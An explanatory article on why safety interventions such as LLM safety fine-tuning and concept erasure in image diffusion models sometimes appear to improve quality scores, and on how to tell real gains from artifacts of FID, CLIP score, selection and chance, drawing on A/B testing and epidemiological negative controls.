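# When safety interventions appear to improve quality: telling real gains from measurement errors

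## What do safety evaluations measure besides safety?

A safety intervention is any change to an AI model, its training data or its sampling that aims to reduce harmful output. Developers might train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs, or edit an image generator so that it stops drawing nudity. Papers that propose such a change usually report scores for harmful output before and after it, along with scores for other tasks the model should still do well, such as answering exam questions or drawing a dog on request.

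Most researchers expect a safety intervention to slightly lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks, a loss they call the alignment tax. Occasionally, a model loses the ability to produce something harmful and appears to improve at an unrelated task. The gain may be real, or it may come from the way the task is scored, from chance, or from test material that was included in the training data. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the scores work.

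### The alignment tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a subtraction. They run a test of general ability on the base model (the model before the intervention), run it again on the changed model, and take the difference:

tax = score of the base model − score of the changed model

The safety tax is the drop in a model's scores on other abilities after safety training, so a negative tax is an improvement. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, was fine-tuned (trained further) on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 56.59 to 97.27. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 71.07 to 70.00. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like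 format and length, it fell from 67.28 to 57.12. The tax was therefore about one point or about ten, depending on the test.

Training can harm some skills much more than others. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers kept its skill at extracting information, lost 3.52 points on a tool-calling task and collapsed on a routing task. Routing came out worst in all eight runs, each with a different random seed. An average over several tests can hide such a collapse. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines general capability as an average of this kind, but sensibly requires that the benchmarks not overlap with the safety training data.

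Sun and colleagues list several reasons why safety training can weaken a model's older skills, including interference and the sensitivity of benchmarks. Interference occurs because training moves the model's weights in directions that lower its error on the safety examples, and some of those directions also affect older skills. For a small weight change Δθ, the error on an older skill changes by roughly ⟨g, Δθ⟩, the inner product of Δθ with g, the gradient of that error (the direction in which it rises fastest). If the product is positive, the skill gets worse, and if it is zero, the skill stays about the same. The product can also be negative, in which case safety training would improve the skill.

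That makes at least one common definition of the tax look too strong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to image classifiers that gained robustness against adversarial inputs but lost accuracy, and it says safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" exact the tax. In the same Llama experiment, however, the score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 22.90 to 24.58. That 1.68-point rise might well be noise, but "usually" still seems safer than "inevitably".

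*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both extra engineering and lost capability as part of a safety technique's tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when this tax is low. Anyone who proposes an intervention therefore has a reason to want capability scores to hold steady or, better still, rise.

### How an image model makes a picture

The best-documented cases of improvement come from text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, give a compact account of how these work. In training, the network sees images with random noise mixed in, together with their captions, and learns to recover the clean image. To make a new picture, the model runs this repair job on nothing but noise:

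1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings.
2. The sampler draws an image of pure random noise. The seed decides which one.
3. The denoising network, usually of a type called a U-Net, looks at the noisy image and the embeddings and predicts which part of the image is noise.
4. The sampler removes some of that noise and hands the result back to the network. After a few dozen rounds a picture is left.

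Most of the work below modifies Stable Diffusion, an open model that does all this on a compressed version of the image and expands it at the end.

One setting in this loop matters a great deal later on. At every round the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler mixes them:

prediction used = w × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without prompt)

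The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the second term is zero and guidance is off. At w = 7.5, a common choice for Stable Diffusion, the sampler takes 7.5 times the prompted prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted one, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the technique as a way to trade diversity against the quality of individual samples. Saharia and colleagues found that raising the scale makes pictures fit their prompts better but, past a point, makes them garish and unnatural. Raising the scale also changes the standard quality score, even though the model stays the same.

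### What concept erasure changes

Concept erasure means editing an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a cartoon character or an artist's style. Researchers have tried editing several parts of the model.

Many methods change the weights of the denoising network. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, which needs only the concept's name and no new images. It uses guidance in reverse. The base model supplies predictions that point away from the concept, and a copy of the model is trained to make those predictions whenever a prompt names the concept. According to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), ESD-u retrains the U-Net, ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers (where the prompt acts on the image), and UCE calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024)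 combines a similar formula with a small trained add-on for each concept, and can erase a hundred concepts at once.

*TEA* (2026) also blocks a forbidden word, but it retrains the text encoder instead of the denoising network so that the word no longer produces forbidden images. The edited encoder can then be used in other image models that rely on the same encoder, which is an advantage according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

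Other methods intervene during sampling and require no retraining. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) steers generation away from inappropriate content. It also introduced I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce such content, which has become the usual test of whether erasure worked. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaVD, which works inside the cross-attention layers. It takes the vector for each word of the prompt and subtracts the part that lies along the vector for the unwanted concept. Methods like these are quick, but anyone with the model's code can switch them off.

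Developers can also filter the training data or screen generated images. Filtering requires retraining the model from scratch, which Lu and colleagues estimate takes more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion.

Whatever the method, concept erasure has two goals, which *TEA* states formally. Prompts for the concept should no longer produce it, and on unrelated prompts the changed model should behave as the base model did, with overall quality intact. Lu and colleagues call the second goal specificity, and ask that the output on unrelated prompts stay close to the original model's. On a strict reading, if erasing nudity changes a picture of a dog, the picture departs from the base model whether it got prettier or uglier.

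### FID, CLIP score and COCO-30K

Most papers check the second half with two automatic scores. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of the field, lists both as widely adopted metrics.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge*. It compares two sets of images, usually generated pictures and real photographs. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a network that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. FID ignores the category and keeps the activity of the last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the textures, shapes and objects in the image. These numbers are the Inception features. For each set, one computes the average of the features (m₁ and m₂) and their covariance matrix, which records how much the features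 vary and which ones vary together (S₁ and S₂). Then

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature the formula shrinks to something easy to read: the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.4 and the standard deviations 0.3 and 0.2, FID is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Two sets with the same averages and covariances score zero, even if they differ in other ways. Heusel and colleagues stopped at these two statistics for practical reasons, and assumed that the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

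"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." tested FID by altering a set of celebrity portraits in six ways, all of which raised the score. Five damaged the images, for example with blur, noise or black rectangles. The sixth replaced some of the portraits with undamaged photographs of other things, which raised FID because they didn't resemble the reference set. A low FID means that a set of images is statistically similar to the reference set, so how well it indicates image quality depends on what the reference set contains.

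CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, that map images and text to vectors in the same space. The score is essentially the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and a higher score means a closer match. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the score for judging captions. It found cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 and multiplied them by 2.5 to spread them out, but not every paper does this. For pictures of Snoopy from the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a CLIP score of 74.43, while Wang and colleagues report 28.51. The factor of 2.5 would explain nearly all of the gap. In erasure papers, a low score is better on prompts for the erased concept, and a high score is better on other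 prompts.

Both scores need prompts, and the usual source is MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. In the COCO-30K test, the model generates an image for each of 30,000 random captions from the validation set. FID compares these images with the real photographs, and CLIP score compares each image with its caption. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023) calls this the standard evaluation for text-to-image models.

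Results are hard to compare across papers. For the same unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, Lyu and colleagues report an FID of 13.24 and Lu and colleagues report 14.04. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* reports 9.22 for the closely related version 1.5, using a guidance scale of 3 and 250 sampling steps. Saharia and colleagues, who also used COCO-30K, cautioned that FID does not fully match human perception and that CLIP cannot count, and they also used human raters.

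### One label, two questions

FID needs a reference set, and papers on concept erasure differ in which one they use. FID measures how closely the pictures resemble photographs if the reference set is real photographs, and how much the intervention changed the pictures if it is the base model's own output.

Lyu and colleagues use both in one paper. For concepts that should survive, they generate 800 images with the changed model and compare them with the base model's images of the same concept. For general quality they run COCO-30K against photographs, and they mark that version FID_g to keep the two apart. The answers can look very different. After ESD had erased Snoopy, its pictures of dogs stood at a distance of 45.94 from the base model's dogs, which suggests a substantial change. On COCO-30K the same edited model scored 13.68 against the base model's 13.24, which looks like hardly any.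 (The prompts and the numbers of images differ, so the two figures do not share a scale.)

Wang and colleagues define FID only as a measure of preservation, comparing images generated before and after a concept is erased. When they erased Snoopy, the FID for dog images was 2.32 with AdaVD and 43.27 with MACE. AdaVD therefore changed the dog images much less, but the scores give little evidence about which method's dogs look more realistic. If the base model drew dogs with five legs, a method that preserved this error would score close to zero.

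The choice of reference images also determines whether FID can show an improvement. If the reference is the base model's own images, the base model already scores zero, or near zero if the seeds differ, and no intervention can do better. A modified model can score better than the base model only when FID is measured against photographs.

Lu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to forget "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, an automatic detector found 111 exposed body parts, down from 743, as intended. On COCO-30K, which consists of captions of everyday scenes, the FID against real photographs also fell, from 14.04 to 13.42, meaning that the model's images were closer to the photographs by this measure than the original model's were.

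## Why should an unexpected improvement raise doubt?

It isn't obvious why erasing nudity from a model should make its pictures of buses and kitchens look more like photographs. The pictures in Lu and colleagues' test may really have improved. We can estimate how often such unintended gains are real even before looking at how FID behaves.

### How likely is the gain to be real?

Suppose 1,000 research groups each build a safety intervention, and 2% of the interventions truly improve image quality. When an improvement is real, the quality score shows it 80% of the time. When there is none, noise or a metric artifact (a change in the score that doesn't reflect a change in quality) still produces an apparent gain 20% of the time. Then:

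- 20 interventions truly improve quality, and 16 of them show a gain.
- 980 do not, and 196 of them show a gain anyway.

So 212 groups see a gain, and only 16 of them, about 7.5%, have a real one.

Now suppose each of the 212 groups runs a check, such as asking human raters to compare the pictures, and that the check passes 90% of real gains and 20% of false ones. About 14 real gains and 39 false ones pass, so about 27% of the gains that pass are real. A second check with the same pass rates leaves 13 real gains and 8 false ones, which raises the share of real gains to about 62%.

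The odds that an intervention improves quality start at 1 to 49. Seeing a gain multiplies them by 4 (80% divided by 20%), and each check the gain passes multiplies them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). Multiplying again for each check is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that a false gain that passes one is no more likely than other false gains to pass the next. Two scores that both rely on Inception features would probably share many of their errors, so the second would add little evidence.

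These inputs are illustrative, and the answer moves a lot with them:

| Interventions that truly improve quality | Others that show a false gain | Chance a gain is real | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 7.5% | 27% | 62% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 67% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 2% | 8% | 29% |
| 2% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 87% |
| 2% | 50% | 3% | 13% | 40% |

The chance that a real gain shows up matters much less. Raising it from 80% to 100% only moves the 7.5% to about 9%.

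The closest evidence on whether 2% is too pessimistic comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a website to randomly chosen users and compares the results. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often the changes that companies test are improvements: about 33% at Microsoft, 10% at Netflix and 8% in Airbnb's search. Those teams were trying to improve what they measured, whereas a group that erases nudity from an image model isn't trying to improve its pictures of buses. A rate below 8% therefore seems fair, although 2% is still a guess.

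They also used the formula above with a false-gain rate of only 2.5%, the rate that chance alone produces at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 6% of Microsoft's significant gains would then be false, and about 26% of Airbnb's. The 20% rate in the example is higher because it includes artifacts, and a significance test can't rule out a flaw that pushes the score the same way every time. Even at 2.5%, a success rate of 2% would make about 60% of the significant gains false.

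### Twyman's law

People who run A/B tests have a rule of thumb called Twyman's law, after the media researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." The reasoning is that errors large enough to produce a striking number are usually more common than real effects of that size. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Kohavi (2023) recalls invoking the law many times at Microsoft and Airbnb, and says that "probably 9 out of 10 times" someone then found a flaw that invalidated the result. He gives this figure from memory rather than from a count, but he has seen tens of thousands of experiments.

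In 2023 a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of a website's square buttons had raised the share of visits with a click from 7.19% to 11.18%. This relative gain of 55% was statistically significant, but it came from only 919 visits. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues doubted the result because, in their experience, changes to a website rarely move a metric by more than 2% or 3%. They asked 87 people with experience of A/B tests to guess the gain. The median guess was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. Three websites then repeated the comparison, with roughly 1.9, 2.2 and 2.9 million users. The gains were 0.73%, 0.29% and 0.16%, and none was statistically significant.

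More data exposed that error, but it wouldn't expose every error. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which extra code slightly slowed the page after each click, and users seemed to click more. In fact, some browsers had been dropping the messages that record clicks, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive. In another experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Bing had counted the queries and revenue correctly, and a rerun would have shown the same increases, but they weren't good measures of whether the search engine had improved.

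### Negative controls

Kohavi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which metrics unrelated to the change moved in unexpected directions, with high statistical significance. They reran it on a larger sample, and many of the effects disappeared. The effects had appeared because Bing reused the same groups of users from one experiment to the next, so a bad experience in one experiment could affect how people behaved in a later one, in one case for more than three months.

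Epidemiologists would call those unrelated metrics negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment should not affect and that researchers measure to reveal errors in a study. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term in epidemiology. The treatment must have no causal effect on a good negative control, and the control must be open to the same biases as the outcome the researchers care about.

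In the best-known example, many studies found that older people who got the flu vaccine were about 50% less likely to die in winter. Yet flu accounted for only about 5% of winter deaths, as *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people* points out, so the vaccine seemed to prevent ten times as many deaths as the disease caused.

In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Jackson and colleagues looked for the error by comparing the death rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after each flu season. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. A flu vaccine can't save many lives when little flu is circulating, so deaths before the season served as the negative control. In a fair comparison, the relative risk (the risk of death for vaccinated people divided by that for unvaccinated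 people) would be about 1 before the season and fall when flu arrived. Instead it was 0.39 before the season, 0.56 during it and 0.74 after it.

The vaccine therefore looked most effective before flu season, when there was no flu for it to prevent. Jackson and colleagues attributed this to healthier people being more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for people's recorded diagnoses made the problem worse, moving the estimates further from 1. The researchers concluded that the bias was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit during flu season. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found a similar pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada.

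*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* describes one objection to this reading, which is that some flu circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine might really save lives then. The same review describes a reanalysis that used a method closer to random assignment and found that the off-season benefit vanished, which supports the original explanation. A failed negative control means that an estimate contains an error, but the true effect may still be above zero. A later study of older people in Navarra, Spain, *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, found 16% lower mortality among the vaccinated, which is far less than 50% but would still be well worth having.

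In concept erasure, the treatment is the edit to the model and the outcome of interest is how much nudity the model still generates. Image quality on everyday captions can serve as a negative control, because removing nudity should have almost no effect on it. If FID improves, something other than the removal of nudity may have changed the score, such as the extra training, a different sampling setting or a different number of images. The same error could distort other comparisons in the paper. If an unexplained error can lower FID by 0.6, a lead of 0.3 over a rival method is weak evidence of better quality.

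The analogy is imperfect, because an edit to the network's weights can affect how it draws buses, and some of the gains do appear to be real. A better FID is a reason to look for an error, but it doesn't prove there is one. Placebo fine-tuning, which copies the training steps without the safety content, gives a cleaner comparison. *Negative controls* warns that a reassuring result can also mislead, because two opposing biases may cancel out and leave a control looking normal. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will treat as a null result, which here would mean stating how far FID can move before it counts as a change.

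### Reporting the best of many

Researchers usually train several versions of a model, with different learning rates, numbers of training steps and strengths of erasure, and report the one that did best. Suppose ten versions are all equally good, with a true FID of 14.0, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the best of the ten will score about 13.7, and the best of twenty would score about 13.6. Anyone who sees only the best score will think the intervention improved the model.

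Selection also changes the earlier calculation. If a group tries five versions, and each has an independent 20% chance of showing a false gain, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The chance that a reported gain is real then falls from 7.5% to about 3%, barely above the initial 2%.

This affects real gains too, and statisticians call it the winner's curse. Kohavi simulated 10,000 A/B tests of a change that truly raised clicks by 5%, with far too few visitors to detect a gain of that size reliably. Among the statistically significant results, the average measured gain was 23%. The tests were so noisy that a result had to be several times larger than the true gain to count as significant. A field that mostly publishes significant results will therefore exaggerate its effects, even if every lab reports its work honestly.

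*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to guard against lucky results. When a change to a search engine does well, the team repeats the experiment, and only the second result counts towards the team's credit. The team may have noticed the first result partly because it was lucky, but there is no reason to expect the second to be lucky too. An image lab could similarly choose its best version on one set of captions and seeds and report the score on another. That would remove the effect of luck, but an artifact would show up again in the second set.

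### Uneven scrutiny

One objection is that researchers who check only surprising results will miss errors that support what they already believe. Suppose ten studies test interventions that have no effect on quality, and errors make five of them show a gain of 0.5 points and the other five a loss of 0.5. The average is zero, which is correct. Reviewers who expect an alignment tax check only the gains and throw out four of them. The remaining six studies show an average loss of 0.33, which looks like evidence for a tax that doesn't exist. Reviewers may then cite that evidence as a reason to doubt the next gain.

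Too much doubt is also harmful, because some surprising improvements are real. Kohavi and colleagues mention a change to the titles of ads on Bing that the company had rated as a low priority. It took days to code and was worth more than $100 million a year.

I think the best reply is to run the same checks on every result, whichever way it points.

Web companies have automated some of these checks. If an experiment should split users equally but puts 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other, the system marks the result invalid, whether or not it was welcome, because a fair split would almost never be that uneven.

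Such a check can find problems that nobody suspected. The Upworthy Research Archive holds 32,487 experiments in which a news website tested different headlines. Matias, Munger and colleagues published the archive and later reported in *Author Correction* (2024) that the website may not have assigned headlines to readers at random in 7,004 of the experiments (22%). One sign was that some headlines in a test had reached more readers than others. Anyone could have checked this without knowing which headline won.

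For image models, this means that readers should ask the same questions about seeds, sample size and selection whether a paper reports that FID rose by 0.6 after an intervention or fell by 0.6. The two results may still deserve different levels of confidence. If 60% of interventions slightly lower quality and the other numbers from the first example stay the same, a reported loss is real about 86% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a reported gain. Among results that have passed a check, the figures are about 96% for losses and 27% for gains. But this difference in confidence is justified only if the 60% comes from studies that went through the same checks.

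## Which image-safety methods have reported better quality than the model they changed?

When Lu and colleagues used MACE to erase nudity, FID improved from 14.04 to 13.42, but CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 29.41, so the pictures matched their captions less well. When they used it to erase the styles of 100 artists, FID improved more, to 12.71, and CLIP score fell to 29.51.

The MACE paper also tested six other methods on the same 30,000 captions. For nudity removal, only Forget-Me-Not (FMN) among the six had a better (lower) FID than the base model, at 13.52. UCE was almost level with the base model at 14.07, and ESD-u was about a point worse at 15.10. MACE had the lowest FID of the seven methods and also the lowest CLIP score.

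Lu and colleagues called MACE's FID impressive, but they didn't claim that erasing nudity makes pictures better. They wrote that this kind of fine-tuning often shows no "consistent trend" in FID or CLIP score, and they accept any result within a reasonable range. Their experiment with artists supports this. UCE's FID was very close to the base model's after erasing nudity, but it was 77.72 after erasing 100 artists. FMN's was 13.99, slightly better than the base model's, but FMN had apparently erased nothing, since its pictures matched prompts naming those artists exactly as well as before.

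### Other cases

Three later papers contain similar results. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduced DES, which retrains the text encoder. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retested DES, MACE and six other published methods, and introduced a new method, SAGE. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of erasing nudity. The table lists the main cases in which the changed model had a lower FID than the base model.

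| Method and erased concept | Source | FID before → after | CLIP score before → after | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE, nudity | Lu and colleagues | 14.04 → 13.42 | 31.34 → 29.41 | 30,000 |
| MACE, 100 artists | Lu and colleagues | 14.04 → 12.71 | 31.34 → 29.51 | 30,000 |
| FMN, nudity | Lu and colleagues | 14.04 → 13.52 | 31.34 → 30.39 | 30,000 |
| DES, nudity | Ahn and Jung | 16.57 → 15.44 | 26.46 → 25.52 | 10,000 |
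| UCE, Van Gogh | Ahn and Jung | 16.70 → 16.31 | not given | 10,000 |
| DES, nudity | Yousaf and colleagues | 17.23 → 16.23 | 26.5 → 25.5 | 10,000 |
| SAGE, nudity | Yousaf and colleagues | 17.23 → 15.93 | 26.5 → 26.4 | 10,000 |
| EAP, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 17.87 → 17.46 | 0.247 → 0.233 | 10,000 |
| FMN, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 17.87 → 17.71 | 0.247 → 0.240 | 10,000 |
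| RECE, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 17.87 → 17.78 | 0.247 → 0.234 | 10,000 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the papers used different images and settings. Komaei Koma and colleagues also measured CLIP score on a separate set of harmless prompts and reported it on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP score fell in every row that includes it. The improvements in FID are all smaller than 1.4 points, and the smallest may be due to chance.

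### How DES works

DES changes the embeddings that the text encoder produces for unsafe prompts. Ahn and Jung started with 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, DES finds the safe prompt whose embedding is least similar to it, and then moves that safe embedding away from nudity:

target = s − α × n / ‖n‖

Here s is the embedding of the safe prompt, n is the embedding of the word "nudity", and α is a constant set to 200. Training moves the unsafe prompt's embedding towards this target and keeps the embeddings of safe prompts close to where they were. It also moves the embedding of "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt. The whole process takes 90 seconds.

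On Stable Diffusion v1.5, DES reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in I2P images from 851 to 16. It also improved FID to 15.44, and was the only one of the ten methods compared to have a better FID than the base model. Ahn and Jung mostly describe this improvement as evidence that DES preserves quality.

The improvement depended on what Ahn and Jung erased. When they trained DES to block violence and other harmful content as well, FID worsened from 16.57 to 19.10. When they used it to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4, FID barely changed, from 16.70 to 16.67. UCE had the best FID in the Van Gogh test, even though attacks meant to restore the style still worked 96% of the time. Ahn and Jung gave no error bars because they thought these would require too much computation.

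### Asking questions about the pictures

If a prompt asks for three dogs and the model draws two, the picture can still look realistic. FID doesn't use the prompt, so it can't detect the mistake, and CLIP score often misses it too. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used two tests that check such details.

TIFA, short for Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering, turns each prompt into questions about details such as objects, colours and numbers. Another AI model answers them from the picture, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about two thirds yes-or-no and the rest multiple-choice. Yousaf and colleagues used Qwen-3-32B to answer the questions. GenEval has 553 prompts and checks whether the pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours.

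| Model | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |

DES improved FID by one point, much as it had in the original paper, but lost 4.7 points on TIFA, or 6.2% of the base model's score. The TIFA score fell from 84.1 to 71.1 on questions about food, but by only about a point on questions about spatial relations. Yousaf and colleagues also calculated CLIP scores for DES's images in each category, and food scored about the same as the other categories.

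RECE had a slightly worse FID than the base model, but it followed prompts more accurately than DES on TIFA. Someone choosing between RECE and DES by FID would have picked DES, despite its lower TIFA score. On GenEval, DES scored slightly higher than RECE.

Errors by the model that answers TIFA's questions probably don't explain DES's loss, because DES also scored below the base model on other tests. On GenEval, its score was 6.8% lower than the base model's. On 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words each, a different AI judge gave the base model 56.1 and DES 44.5.

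### Embedding spread

Why would retraining a text encoder to block nudity make an image model worse at drawing food? Yousaf and colleagues think that the training squeezes the embeddings of harmless prompts together, so that the image network receives similar instructions for different requests. They measure this with the embedding spread, which is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean:

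S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here B is the number of prompts, zᵢ is the embedding of prompt i scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of these embeddings. The spread ratio is the changed model's spread divided by the base model's. A ratio below 1 means that the embeddings have bunched together. For example, two embeddings at right angles have a spread of 0.5. If training moves them to 60 degrees apart, the spread drops to 0.25 and the ratio is 0.5.

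They also check whether each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. They divide the number of neighbours common to both models by the number that appear in either. If a prompt keeps three of its five neighbours and gains two new ones, the result is 3/7, or about 0.43.

DES had a spread ratio of 0.80, and AdvUnlearn, which did much worse on TIFA, had about 0.72. Within DES, the ratio was lowest for food, at 0.68. Across categories, the loss on TIFA had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with the neighbour measure.

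These correlations come from only a few categories and don't show that bunching causes the loss. Bunching also can't explain every method's loss. MACE edits the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged, so its spread ratio must be exactly 1, yet its TIFA score fell about three times as much as that of DES.

SAGE provides stronger evidence because it changes the embeddings by design. It adds two penalties to DES's training, one for letting the embeddings' spread fall below the base model's and one for disturbing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from DES's 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour penalty alone raised it to 76.0, almost the base model's 76.3. Keeping the embeddings spread out seems to help, but preserving similarities between neighbouring prompts may matter more.

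### Did SAGE make the pictures better?

SAGE's FID of 15.93 is also better than the base model's 17.23. Yousaf and colleagues say this indicates "stronger distributional alignment with real images". That is true of the Inception features, but it doesn't show that the pictures look more realistic, and their TIFA result doesn't support that claim either.

TIFA fell slightly, from 76.3 to 75.4. GenEval also fell by one point, and the score on long prompts fell from 56.1 to 53.0. These results suggest that SAGE did little harm, which is an achievement for a method that cut the average success rate of attacks from 67.6% to 1.2%. But they aren't evidence of improvement, and TIFA wouldn't detect a gain in realism because it only checks whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. On a newer model, Stable Diffusion v2.1, SAGE reduced the score more, from 79.1 to 75.7.

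Yousaf and colleagues treat DES's lower FID as part of an illusion, but SAGE is a modified version of DES, and DES alone accounts for 1.00 of the 1.30 points by which SAGE's FID is lower than the base model's. If DES's 1.00-point reduction doesn't show that pictures improved, it is hard to see why SAGE's further 0.30 would.

FID was a poor guide even for choosing between versions of SAGE:

| Penalties added to DES | FID | TIFA |
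|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 15.74 | 74.5 |
| Both | 15.93 | 75.4 |
| Neighbours only | 15.99 | 76.0 |

The versions with the best and worst FID switch places when ranked by TIFA score. The differences in FID are small, and each version used a single random seed, so the reversal could be a coincidence. A blind comparison by human raters would better show whether any of these versions produces more realistic pictures than the base model.

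### Compositional damage

*Erasure or Erosion?* tests whether erasing nudity damages a model's ability to combine things correctly, as in "a green banana and a brown dog". Komaei Koma and colleagues used GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, which covers eight skills, such as giving each object the right colour, placing objects correctly and drawing the right number.

Three of the methods had a better (lower) FID than the base model but a worse average score on T2I-CompBench++, which fell by 6.7% with EAP, 5.1% with RECE and 3.5% with FMN. The three methods that best preserved this score, UCE, SPM and ACE, all had a slightly worse FID than the base model, so FID was not a useful sign of compositional damage in this range.

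FID rose sharply when a method badly damaged the model. EraseDiff lowered the model's T2I-CompBench++ score by 84%, and its FID was 73.11. But AdvUnlearn's FID was only 0.61 worse than the base model's, even though its T2I-CompBench++ score was 37% lower and its pictures often left out the first object in a prompt.

On T2I-CompBench++, 11 of the 17 changed models (one method came in two versions) scored better than the base model on shape, including RECE, which gained 18.5%. A low score for the base model may explain most of these gains. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured it at 0.326, whereas Yousaf and colleagues measured 0.38 for the same model on the same test. Against 0.38, only RECE would still be ahead, by less than 0.01. The two papers roughly agree on the base model's other scores, but it isn't clear which paper's shape score is right.

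### Conflicting results for MACE

Lu and colleagues found that erasing nudity with MACE improved FID by 0.62. Yousaf and colleagues found that MACE worsened FID by 7.64, and Komaei Koma and colleagues found that it worsened FID by 0.95. Neither of the later groups repeated the original test, so their results are not failed replications.

Yousaf and colleagues used 10,000 images instead of the original paper's 30,000. FID tends to be higher with fewer images, which may help explain why the base model's score rose from 14.04 to 17.23. However, the number of images should affect both models roughly equally. The base model's FID rose by about 3 points and MACE's by more than 11, so something else must have changed.

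The weights are one possible explanation. Lu and colleagues trained separate versions of MACE to erase objects, celebrities, artists and nudity. Yousaf and colleagues used publicly available weights but don't say which ones they used for MACE. They probably used a nudity version, because the number of exposed body parts fell from 613 to 70, a reduction similar to the one Lu and colleagues reported.

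The later groups may also have tested different versions of MACE from each other. On GenEval prompts that ask for two objects, Komaei Koma and colleagues found that MACE succeeded 24.2% of the time, while Yousaf and colleagues found 8.8%. The base model scored about 35% in both papers, so the test itself doesn't seem to explain the gap.

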